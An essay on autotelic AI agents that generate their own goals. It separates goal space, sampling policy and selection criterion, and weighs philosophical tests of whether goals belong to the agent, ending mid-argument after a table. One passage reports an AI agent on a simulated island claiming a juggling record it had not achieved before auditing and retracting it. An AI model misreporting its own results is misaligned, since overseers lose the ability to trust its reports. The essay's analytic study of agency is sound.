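# Which part of a goal-generating agent makes its goals its own: the goal space, the sampling policy or the selection criterion

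## How an agent that generates its own goals works

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") is an artificial agent built to pursue goals that it generates through its own internal procedure. Most artificial agents get their goals from outside, such as a score a programmer writes for them to maximise or a request a user types. The idea of autotelic agents comes from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn. Researchers there wanted robots to learn a wide range of skills without anyone listing them beforehand. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the idea in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, where a team of language-model programs invented practice tasks for a robot before any user gave it a task. On one set of later manipulation tasks, the system's success rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than that of a coding agent without that practice.

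A goal-generating agent has three parts that are separable, at least in theory. The goal space is the set of goals the agent can represent, whether or not it ever pursues them. The sampling policy is the procedure that picks the next goal from that space. The selection criterion is the standard for judging whether a goal is worth pursuing.

People often describe these agents as setting their own goals, but designers (the people who build, train or instruct the agent) may have written all three parts. If so, it is unclear in what sense the resulting goals are the agent's. An agent has authorship of a goal when the goal is properly credited to the agent and not to someone else. One of the three parts may settle authorship while the other two hardly matter, but judging that requires a fairly exact understanding of how the parts work.

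### Reinforcement learning with more than one goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (such as the positions of its joints and of the blocks on a table), takes an action (such as a motor command) and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses each action using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a constant no greater than 1, and usually less than 1 so that later rewards count for less. In the textbook version, the reward function is part of the environment, and the agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them.

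A single reward function gives the agent a single objective, which is awkward for a machine with several jobs. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the oven. The robot should get a reward if it is cooking dinner and a penalty if it is making the house safe for a tenant who is leaving for the weekend. So the reward has to depend on the goal, and so does the policy. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and the current goal and returns an action, so the same state can lead to different actions under different goals. One network can then learn to reach many goals, and practice on one often helps with others.

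In the standard multi-goal problem, engineers fix the set of goals, write the reward function for each, and tell the agent which to pursue, so the agent is not the source of its goals. Work in this area still typically assumes a predefined set of goals or a fixed distribution over them, according to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving.

Most of the field now uses the account of goals from Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022. They define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal, such as three coordinates for a block's target position, and R is a function that measures whether, or to what extent, the agent has achieved the goal. They call R a goal-achievement function,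 which can be shortened to "achievement test".

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, introduced simulated tasks for a robot arm in which the goal is a target position in three dimensions. The achievement test returns 0 if the object is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. Goals can also be sentences, such as "grow any blue object", in which case the test is a classifier that determines whether the sentence is true of the current state.

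The survey took its definition from psychology, where a goal is a mental representation of some future thing that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. The survey's version pairs a representation with a test. The only commitment left is that the policy acts on whatever goal it receives, and the pair doesn't include a reason for committing to that particular goal.

Some curious agents don't have goals in this sense. They get extra reward for surprise, or for errors in their own predictions, and so tend to seek out unfamiliar situations, but they have no representation of an outcome to bring about. Colas and colleagues reserve "autotelic" for agents that are both intrinsically motivated and goal-conditioned.

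### The loop

Colas and colleagues set out the general algorithm as a loop. The agent starts with an empty memory and an untrained policy, and then repeats these steps:

1. Observe. The environment resets and the agent reads the starting state.
2. Sample a goal. The sampling policy takes the starting state and the goal space and returns one goal.
3. Act. The goal-conditioned policy runs with that goal as input, and the agent stores what happened at each step: the state, the action and the state that followed.
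4. Score. The agent draws a batch of stored steps from memory and computes a reward for each with its own achievement test.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the scored steps.
6. Update the goal representations, the achievement tests and the sampling policy.

Step 4 includes hindsight relabelling. Suppose the arm tried to put a block on the left of the table and the block ended up on the right. The attempt failed at the original goal but achieved the goal "block on the right", so the agent can swap the goal label and learn from the episode. This works because the agent holds the achievement tests itself and can apply any of them to any past attempt.

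The main difference from textbook reinforcement learning is that the agent itself holds the tests for whether it has reached its goals. Nisioti and colleagues draw the agent's boundary around both the reward function and the goal sampler, whereas the classical picture puts the reward function in the environment. This boundary only marks where the computation happens, and an engineer can still have written every line of a reward function that runs inside the agent.

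Besides learning the policy, the survey lists four learning problems for the agent. In the table below, the middle column illustrates each problem with an arm that moves blocks, and the last column shows which of the three components it belongs to.

| Learning problem | Illustration | Component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representing goals | Turning "the block on the shelf" into a few numbers | Goal space |
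| The support of the goal distribution | Knowing which of those numbers stand for valid goals | Goal space |
| The distribution from which to sample | How often to draw each goal | Sampling policy |
| Achievement functions | Telling whether the block has arrived | Goal space, since every goal includes its test |

Few architectures tackle all four. Most take the goal space from their designers, including the tests for whether a goal has been achieved. Colas and colleagues accordingly use a minimal definition in their survey, calling an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when the other three items are predefined. Elsewhere in the survey they describe autotelic agents as learning to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals, but the minimal definition determines which systems count. Under it, the agents in the experiments of Nisioti and colleagues qualify even though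 they draw goals at random from a fixed, predefined set. Agent57, a game-playing system whose makers never mentioned goals, also qualifies if one draws the agent's boundary in the right place.

The table has no row for the selection criterion, since three of its four problems concern the goal space and the other concerns the sampling policy. The criterion enters the loop at step 6, when the agent updates its sampling policy, because an update has to be an improvement by some measure. The survey treats that measure as a matter of curriculum design. The aim is long-term improvement across the goal space, but an algorithm usually cannot optimise that directly, so designers substitute something easier to compute. Some systems prioritise goals of intermediate difficulty, some prioritise goals unlike those already reached, and others prioritise goals with high learning progress, meaning the change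 in an agent's success rate on a goal over a period of practice. Each of these is a selection criterion, and the loop has no step for updating whichever one is used.

### Having done it, and its being worth doing

The achievement test checks whether the agent has reached a goal, such as stacking blocks, while the selection criterion determines whether that goal is worth the agent's time. Even a very precise test of whether the blocks are stacked can't establish whether stacking them is worthwhile. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls the output of both a reward.

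The separation is clearest in an earlier framework on which the survey builds, presented in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017). After every attempt, the agent computes two rewards. The first measures how well the attempt went for the goal it was pursuing, and the agent uses it to find better ways of reaching goals. The second is an intrinsic reward that rates how interesting the choice of goal was, given past attempts. The paper's main example is learning progress on nearby goals. The agent uses this second reward to update the procedure that picks goals.

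The same paper has an example that shows the difference between the achievement test and the selection criterion. A wheeled robot can push a ball around a square room measuring 10 by 10, and its goal space includes moving the ball by 100 units in each direction. The achievement test compares the distance the ball moved with the distance requested and correctly returns a failure every time. A selection criterion that favours progress will give this goal almost no value, since practice brings the robot no closer to it. The same criterion gives equally little value to a goal the robot has mastered, which passes the test on every attempt.

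Zhang and colleagues' robot system divides the work in the same way, with newer parts. A language model proposes candidate tasks for the scene. A formula then scores each candidate by multiplying its novelty (how rarely the robot has tried that combination of objects and skills) by a measure of how learnable it is. The learnability measure is 4r(1 − r), where r is the robot's estimated success rate on the skills the task needs. It equals 1 when r is one half and falls to 0 when success is certain or impossible. The robot practises the task with the highest score, and a separate program, the Goal Verifier, judges whether the attempt succeeded. The goal space is very open, since it includes more or less any task the language model can describe for the scene, but Zhang and colleagues wrote the selection criterion as a one-line formula.

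The achievement test and the criterion are separate but connected, because learning progress is a change in success rates, and success rates come from achievement tests. If someone tightened the test for stacking so that a crooked tower no longer counted, the recorded success rate would fall, and the criterion might then rank stacking differently even though the criterion itself had not changed. Anyone who wants to conclude from a shift in an agent's choices that its values have shifted must first rule out a change in the achievement tests.

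### An invented arm

An invented example, with invented numbers, helps distinguish the parts. A simulated robot arm has four goals: stacking one block on another, pushing a block to a mark, throwing a block into a bin and folding a cloth. Over one stretch of practice, its success rates changed as follows.

| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack | 0.30 | 0.50 |
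| Push | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Throw | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fold | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The designers supplied the goal space by choosing the four goals and writing an achievement test for each. They also supplied the selection criterion, learning progress, and had to decide whether a fall in the success rate should attract as much practice as a rise. The sampling policy is only partly the designers' work. They wrote the rule that turns learning progress into a probability for each goal, but the arm runs the rule on figures from its own history of attempts, and nobody tells it which goal to take next. Two copies with different luck in their early practice could therefore end up drawing quite different goals.

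The invented arm is a simpler version of a real system. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated arm facing two cubes on a table. It had four kinds of goal: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a target, picking a cube up and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on the other. Some experiments added impossible goals as distractions, such as pushing a cube out of reach. The agent used about one episode in ten to test itself, recorded its successes and failures for each kind of goal, and favoured the kinds where its success rate was changing. Within each kind, it drew the exact target at random. As with the invented arm, the researchers wrote the goal spaces, the reward functions and the progress rule, and the agent drew the next goal.

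### Three strengths of claim

Whether such an agent is self-determining depends on how strong a sense of the word is meant. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), who build such agents, openly choose a weak sense. They start from the etymology of "autonomous", which is deciding on one's own rules. But an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for human needs, would in their view be useless and perhaps dangerous. They settle instead on the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. At least three claims about self-determination fall between these two senses.

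The weak self-determination claim is that nobody tells the agent which goal to pursue next. This is true of CURIOUS, which Colas and colleagues contrast with the common view that an agent must "comply with the desires of an engineer" and pursue the goal it is asked to pursue. The claim is easy to check, since one only has to look for an outside assignment. It is also easy to satisfy, because it is equally true of an agent that picks at random among its designers' goals.

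The middle self-determination claim is that the agent's own standards explain what it pursues over time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example. They left coding assistants on a simulated island for thirty hours with no assigned task. One agent laid out a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it went through the list of what it had already built and built a shape that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. A preference for variety would explain the series far better than chance would.

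It is harder to say whether the preference was the agent's own, because the researchers wrote a file in its workspace that described it as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that in earlier autotelic systems, an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress still defines what counts as development. On that view, CURIOUS satisfies the weak claim but not the middle one.

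The strong self-determination claim is that the agent can also examine and revise those standards. Another agent on the island had celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", but it later audited the record and found that the cycles had been too quick for the block to have flown at all. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. The agent did revise a standard, but only its test for what counts as a juggling catch. As far as the episode shows, it did not examine whether a juggling record was worth having. To satisfy the strong claim, it would have had to ask whether records were worth chasing, and to choose differently afterwards if the answer was no. The invented arm would have to do the same with learning progress, and its loop has no step for doing so.

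The three claims seem to depend on different components. The weak claim seems to need only a sampling policy that runs without outside assignment. The middle claim mentions standards, which suggests that it depends on the selection criterion, though if designers have narrowed the goal space to four items, any standard may explain little about the agent's goals. The strong claim also needs a process that acts on the criterion itself. Which components each claim requires, and whether the agent must have authored them or merely contain them, depends on what makes a goal or standard an agent's own.

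## What makes a goal or a standard an agent's own

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people, in discussions of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions they have proposed into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are that person's own. An agent can be highly competent and still pursue only somebody else's goals. Evidence that an agent plans well or copes with surprises therefore doesn't show that its goals are its own, which is a question of authenticity.

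Autonomy can also be partial. An addicted smoker may run the rest of her life well but have no control over this one habit. We can therefore ask whether a particular goal or standard is the agent's own and, for an artificial agent, ask the same about a particular component. There are at least five tests of ownership. Each applies to any part of an agent's make-up, and the same part can pass some tests and fail others.

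### Origin

An item passes the origin test if the agent's own processes produced it and nobody else supplied it. Suppose a user asks an assistant program to book a flight to Lisbon, and the program plans to compare three airlines. The test correctly attributes the goal of getting the user to Lisbon to the user and the plan to the program, and a transcript is usually enough to apply it.

Human cases are harder. Someone standing on a high balcony may feel a sudden urge to jump. Her own brain produced the urge without anyone suggesting it, yet she can truthfully say that she doesn't want to jump. Someone else may spend twenty years campaigning for clean rivers because a friend talked her into it, and it would be odd to deny that the goal is now hers. Most of what people care about reached them through parents, teachers and friends, and Joseph Raz's description of the autonomous person as "part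 author" of her own life allows for this.

The test also needs a rule for how far back to look for a source. The assistant's own processes produced the plan to compare airlines, but a company's training produced those processes. If the source is whatever made the agent, nothing in any agent passes, because people did not make themselves either. If only the nearest source counts, a program that draws its goals from a random number generator is the source of all of them. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes, and the test doesn't supply one.

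### Authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework for AI assistants that run continuously. It classifies an agent as delegated if an operative mandate exists and autonomous if none does, regardless of where the agent's goals came from. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of someone, called the principal, who creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it.

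On this definition, an agent's autonomy does not depend on where its goals came from. The agent may have generated them itself, had them since its creation, or received them from somebody who gave up any further say in them. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step.

Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. An owner controls whether the agent runs, but becomes its principal by recording goals for it and keeping the authority to revoke or override them. On this account, a car that people call autonomous is a delegated system, however well it drives, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. This is sensible, since few people would say that the car has its own reasons for going there.

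A single goal or standard passes the authority test, then, if nobody else retains the authority to override or revoke it. "Authority" has to mean more than physical power, because a strong enough person can stop anyone's plans. The mandate is one way to distinguish the two, but it leaves the position of designers unclear. Ferreira counts the temperature setting on a thermostat as a minimal mandate, since the person who sets it gives the device a task. A setting that only tunes a service the system already provides doesn't count, because the behaviour then originates in the designer's objectives. So a designer's objectives can shape a system's behaviour without anyone holding a mandate over it.

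The paper's own example of an autonomous agent, a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself, shows the difficulty. The designers normally choose winning as the program's objective and can rewrite it. Ferreira can reply that the program doesn't play on anybody's behalf, so there is no mandate to revoke. But one may reasonably think that the designers' power to rewrite the objective matters more to whether winning is the program's own goal than the absence of a principal does.

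A change in legal circumstances can also change the result of the authority test. Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of cataloguing every photograph of a bridge and reserves the right to change that goal. The company then goes bankrupt, and nobody inherits the right. Under the test, the goal becomes the agent's own on the day of the bankruptcy, although nothing inside the agent has changed. Ferreira accepts such results, holding that a transfer of goals without retained authority ends the delegation. This is a good account of who is responsible for the agent's behaviour from then on, a central concern of the framework, but a much less convincing account of who deserves credit for the goal.

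The test has a counterpart in debates about people. Some philosophers hold that an autonomous person must have substantive independence, meaning that other people do not constrain her as she forms her desires and plans. Their opponents point to people who freely choose to live under someone else's command, such as a novice who takes a vow of obedience. Her abbot can override almost any plan she makes, but her devotion may still be entirely her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denying that such a person is autonomous risks reserving the word for ways of life that a particular theory's proponents approve of.

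### Endorsement

The river campaigner and the novice both stand behind what they are doing, which neither origin nor authority captures. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act.

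Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so he can understand his patients. The doctor has a second-order desire, since he wants to have the craving, but no second-order volition in its favour, because he does not want it to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a force he has not made his own. The willing addict has the same craving and wants to have it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. Frankfurt does not count the wanton as a person, however clever he is at getting the drug.

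A desire or standard passes the endorsement test if the agent it moves approves of it on reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but doesn't want to want to smoke. Her smoking isn't part of her authentic self, and to the extent that she can't change the habit, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. The test also handles the cases that are difficult for the origin test. The urge of the woman on the balcony fails because she rejects it, and the campaigner's cause passes because she approves of it.

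Gerald Dworkin, whom philosophers often pair with Frankfurt, added a requirement of procedural independence. The reflection must be free of influences that subvert it, such as hypnosis, manipulation or coercive persuasion. This requirement does not limit what a person may endorse, so the novice can meet it. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin put less emphasis on a match between the two levels of desire and more on the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them.

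Even without manipulation, it is unclear what the approval consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma over what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it means only acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction, and the test counts too many desires as a person's own. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. For example, a man's competitiveness is still his own even if he thinks he is too competitive and wishes he weren't.

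A more damaging objection is that other people can produce an agent's endorsement of a desire as well as the desire. A person who grows up under oppression may come to approve of the desires it gave her. Her reflective judgements are then as tainted as her everyday choices, and it is hard to see why her higher-order attitudes should represent her own standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of origins and treats it as the primary objection to accounts like Frankfurt's. Gary Watson and Charles Taylor would look to the person's values instead of her higher-order attitudes.

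One line of text can be enough to implant an endorsement in a language model. If Cloos and colleagues had added to their island assistant's file that it was glad to be curious and easily bored, the same text might have produced both the preference and the assistant's approval of it. The assistant could then consistently report that it endorsed its curiosity, but the report would be little evidence of whose standard it was. Checking the approval against a higher level of approval raises the same question again, which starts a regress.

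Procedural independence should exclude implanted approval, but it depends on distinguishing influences that subvert reflection from those that inform it. A good teacher and a skilled propagandist can both leave a student with firm convictions that she endorses, so telling the two apart requires looking at how she came to hold them.

### History

John Christman and Alfred Mele both make a person's history part of the test for whether a desire is her own. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman argues that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had attended to the process. Her judgement about the process must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit her ability to reflect.

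On Mele's account, a value passes the history test if the agent did not acquire it through a process that bypassed its capacities to assess and revise what it values. People can weigh one value against another, look for reasons to doubt a value, and work at strengthening or weakening it. A student can use these capacities to evaluate a teacher's arguments, but brainwashing bypasses them. Mele also gives weight to whether the person could, in practice, shed the value afterwards.

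The best-known case comes from Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove the values that compete with it. Beth now loves her long days in the office and, on reflection, approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

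Ann and Beth are psychologically alike in every respect that bears on their devotion to work, so the endorsement test alone can't distinguish them. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous with respect to that devotion and Beth is not. Most readers probably share this intuition, and the history test can explain it, because Ann's values developed through her own powers of assessment, while Beth acquired hers in a way that bypassed those powers.

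Defenders of the structural view reply that only Beth's present make-up matters. Frankfurt himself held that if a person identifies with what moves her, the causes of that identification are irrelevant. Two good arguments support this reply. First, everybody's values have causes they did not choose, including genes, upbringing and the culture they were born into. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a value, Ann's values would be disqualified too. Second, if Beth lives by her new values for forty years, hears every argument against them and keeps them, it seems harsh to insist that they are still the dean's.

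The first argument has little force against Mele, because he objects to bypassing, not to outside causes in general. The second is harder to answer. A defender of the history test can say that Beth judges her new values by those same values, so forty years of approval add no independent check. But the same is true of Ann, who also has only her own values to judge with. The structural view can also explain some of the intuition about Beth. We can say that the dean seriously wronged the woman whose values he erased without denying that the present values belong to the woman who now has them.

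Artificial agents raise a difficulty for the history test that Beth's case does not. Beth had values and could assess them before the dean intervened, but designers often install a standard before the agent can assess anything. If the test only prohibits bypassing the agent's capacity to assess its values, such a standard passes automatically, because there was no capacity to bypass. If the test instead requires the agent to have assessed and accepted the standard, the standard fails, but so do many of the values that children absorb before they can reason about them.

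A later round of training on a model that already shows stable preferences looks more like what happened to Beth. Training changes the model's weights directly, and the designers need not offer it reasons it could reject. Whether this counts as bypassing depends on whether the model could already assess its preferences, which would need separate evidence. In either case, two agents with identical internal states can differ in whether their standards are their own, so no test of present behaviour could establish ownership in this sense.

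### Self-maintenance

A quite different account comes from enactivism, a school in cognitive science that treats thought and perception as activities of a living body in its surroundings. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes how living things produce and maintain themselves, a property enactivists call autopoiesis. An organism's interactions with the world can therefore go well or badly for the organism itself, since they support or threaten its continued existence. Its standards of success come from this need to maintain itself, so nobody has to impose them.

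A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism needs fuel to keep rebuilding the cell. The self-maintenance test generalises from cases like this and holds that a standard belongs to a system only if the system's continued existence depends on meeting it. The bacterium passes this test, but it can't pass the endorsement test because it doesn't reflect on anything. The self-maintenance test also explains why the temperature on a thermostat's dial isn't the thermostat's own standard, since the thermostat will continue to exist even if the room is freezing.

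The dependence must run through the system's own work of maintaining itself, as it does when a cell that stops taking in fuel falls apart. Otherwise, if a company deleted any program that scored below 90% on an exam, the test would count that standard as the program's own, because the program's existence would depend on meeting it, even though the company imposed both the standard and the penalty. A robot that has to recharge its battery is an intermediate case. It stops working if it doesn't recharge, but its parts don't decay for lack of charge, and somebody else built and repairs them.

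People often hold standards that have no connection with survival, and some hold standards that threaten it. A hunger striker risks death for a political cause that may be more her own than anything else in her life. Some enactivists respond by including habits, skills and social identities, as well as the body, in what an agent maintains. On this view, the hunger striker is maintaining herself as a certain kind of person. That helps with her case, but a smoking habit also sustains itself by renewing the craving that leads to the next cigarette. By this wider test, a smoker's addiction seems to be her own standard, even though she rejects it.

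Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether an AI agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria of success come from the agent or from outside. In their view, a supervised learning system can neither evaluate its own behaviour nor supply its own criteria, because it can measure correctness only by comparing its outputs with labels that people provide. They reach the same conclusion about language models, which they say cannot evaluate their outputs without an external signal.

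On self-evaluation, that seems too strong for current agents, since the island assistant was evaluating its own work when it audited and cancelled its juggling record. But its criteria still fail the self-maintenance test, however carefully it applied them, because its continued existence did not depend on juggling well. Rafiee and Sutton find reinforcement learning closer to the enactive picture, because its agents learn from their own actions and the results, but they say key elements are still missing or weakly developed. *Transforming Agency* (2024) draws on embodied and enactive theories to argue more generally that language models are not autonomous agents.

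### Two opposed verdicts on AI

Two philosophers who consider goal-setting AI directly seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an artificial system's goals always depend on human ones. Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the data are ambiguous. The program may have learned to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed, so in one sense it makes the decision by itself. But the decision only makes sense given the wider aim of encouraging people to seek help, which the designers set.

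Popa allows that a system might set its own goals, but holds that these would be sub-goals serving its design's higher-level goals. Popa extends the argument even to artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might build them that way because it costs less than making every generation from scratch, and the research project would then explain why the offspring exist. Animals are different, in Popa's view, because survival and reproduction are goals we can attribute to the animal itself, even if it cannot represent them.

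The argument works well when the designers' goal operates inside the system and the system's other goals serve it. Comparing airlines, for example, is a sub-goal of booking the user's flight. The argument works less well when the designers' purpose only explains why the system exists. Parents may have a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, but the child's later plan to study music is not a sub-goal of farming. Popa needs a reason to treat every artificial goal as a sub-goal, like comparing airlines, and none as independent, like studying music. The contrast with animals could supply one, but it would bring in something close to the self-maintenance test. Wolfhart Totschnig disagrees with the conclusion, arguing that an artificial agent could come to change even its final goals.

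Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argues in a 2025 paper in *AI and Ethics* that two AI agents have functional free will, which means that an observer has to assume free will to understand and predict what they do. The agents are Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. The paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, and that create goals for themselves and break them into plans. Martela does not claim that Voyager or Spitenik is conscious, or that their intentions alter the physical chain of causes.

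Martela draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour well, and on three conditions from the philosopher Christian List. As List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states them, the conditions are:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
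- Causal control: its intentional states are what make the difference to its actions. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have acted the same way.

To avoid attributing free will too widely, List also requires that explaining a system's behavior in terms of choice be better than the alternative explanations. A chess computer can appear to satisfy the other conditions, but a fixed function explains its moves equally well, so there is no need to treat it as making choices.

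List deliberately leaves the source of the system's goals out of the three conditions. He argues that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, nobody would have it. A judge who holds someone responsible for a crime does not first establish that the defendant designed his own character. List also points out that his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because he dislikes alcoholic drinks, yet the choice is still his. In this example, he takes the dislike as given and locates his freedom in how he acts on it.

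This is reasonable for free will but doesn't settle whether an agent's goals are its own. Beth satisfies all three conditions after the brainwashing, since she acts on her desires, could do otherwise and controls what she does. An assassin drone sent to kill a particular person would also satisfy them, although that goal would be the sender's. In the terms used for human autonomy, the conditions are much closer to competency than to authenticity.

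Voyager shows how the two verdicts can both be correct. Its language model proposes tasks, such as crafting a tool or finding a new material, and nobody tells it which to attempt next. But its makers gave the model the overarching goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. Popa would call the tasks sub-goals of that instruction, and by the origin test this is right as far as the overarching goal is concerned. Martela can agree that the instruction came from the makers and still maintain that Voyager chooses among its tasks and controls what it does about them.

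They disagree more about blame. Popa concludes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to retrain it, but the owner is still responsible. Likewise, the drone's developer carries the main responsibility. List argues that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought.

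For a component of an agent, the five tests come to this:

| Test | The component is the agent's own if | What makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | The agent's own processes produced it and nobody else supplied it | Whether the agent approves of it |
| Authority | Nobody else retains the authority to override or revoke it | Where it came from |
| Endorsement | The agent approves of it on reflection, and nothing has subverted that reflection | Who first proposed it |
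| History | The agent did not acquire it by a process that bypassed its capacities to assess and revise it | How strongly the agent approves of it now |
| Self-maintenance | Its standards arise from what the agent must do to keep itself in existence | Whether the agent can reflect on it |

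## The goal space and whether an agent must author its options

Most autotelic agents get their goal spaces from their designers. In the systems that *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reviews, the space is usually bounded and every point in it is a valid goal, such as any position in a maze or any block position the gripper can reach. If an agent must author its goal space to author its goals, hardly any of these agents author their goals, however they choose among them.

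### Representing, reaching and considering

The goal space is the set of goals an agent can represent. It is easy to confuse with the set of goals the agent can reach or the set it would ever consider.

The invented arm can represent stacking, pushing, throwing and folding, but not tying the cloth in a knot, because it has no encoding for a knot and no test that would detect one.

The outcomes the arm can reach depend on its body, skill and surroundings. If someone moved the bin to the far side of the room, the arm would still represent throwing a block into it but would never succeed. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) gives changing the colour of the sky as an example of an impossible goal, and recommends goal representations that leave out whatever the agent cannot control. Designers who follow this advice narrow the goal space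 to outcomes the agent can reach. An agent can also reach outcomes it can't represent. The arm may knock blocks off the table many times a day, but it can't try to do so because it has no such goal.

Which goals the arm would consider depends on its selection criterion and sampling policy. The arm made no learning progress at throwing, so if it samples goals strictly in proportion to learning progress, it will not sample throwing, even though it represents that goal and achieves it one time in twenty.

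People also have options they would never consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses Martin Luther, who refused to recant before Charles V and, according to tradition, said "I can do no other". It also mentions an ordinary person who turns down money to torture someone. Both understand the option they refuse, but their values rule it out, and most of us admire them more for that. Thomas Reid objected to similar praise of the Roman statesman Cato, who was called good because he could not be otherwise. Reid argued that this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more his own work than his existence was. A common reply is that such people formed their characters through earlier choices, when they could still have done otherwise.

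Even if Reid is right about credit, Luther's refusal is evidence of his standards in a way that a gap in the goal space is not evidence of an agent's. The arm hasn't rejected knots, because it can't represent them.

### The argument from the goal space

The argument that the goal space decides authorship has two premises:

1. Whoever fixes what an agent can represent fixes what it can aim at.
2. Whoever fixes what an agent can aim at is the author of its aims.

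It follows that designers who write an agent's goal space are the authors of its aims.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, because having a goal requires a representation of it. But designers don't always fix the space alone. Some agents build it from outcomes they have already experienced, though according to the survey this limits them to goals within the range of their past experience. IMAGINE creates new goals by recombining the language of goals it has already learned. If the arm worked this way and had learned "fold the blue cloth" and "stack the red block", it could set itself the goal "stack the blue cloth", which nobody had given it. But its designers would still have created the recombination rule and set the outer limits of the space, which is all Premise 1 requires.

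Premise 2 requires a stronger sense of "fixes". Fixing the goal space guarantees that the agent's goal belongs to that space, but it determines which goal the agent pursues only if the space contains a single goal. If the space contains four equally likely goals, specifying the agent's goal still takes log₂4 = 2 bits of information.

The designers' choice of goal space explains why the arm is stacking blocks and not tying knots. Stacking and folding are both in the space, so explaining why the arm is stacking and not folding requires the selection criterion and the arm's record of practice. One can reasonably credit the designers with excluding knots and still ask who deserves credit for the preference for stacking.

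### Removing the arm's goals one at a time

If Premise 2 were true of every goal space, the arm would have no authorship to lose, whether it had four goals or one. We can test this by shrinking its space. Suppose the arm draws each goal in proportion to the size of the change in its success rate, counting a fall as much as a rise. The changes were 0.20 for stacking, 0.10 for folding, 0.01 for pushing and zero for throwing, which gives these chances of drawing each goal:

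| Goals in the space | Stack | Fold | Push | Throw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 65% | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| Without throwing | 65% | 32% | 3% | Absent |
| Without throwing or pushing | 67% | 33% | Absent | Absent |
| Stacking only | 100% | Absent | Absent | Absent |

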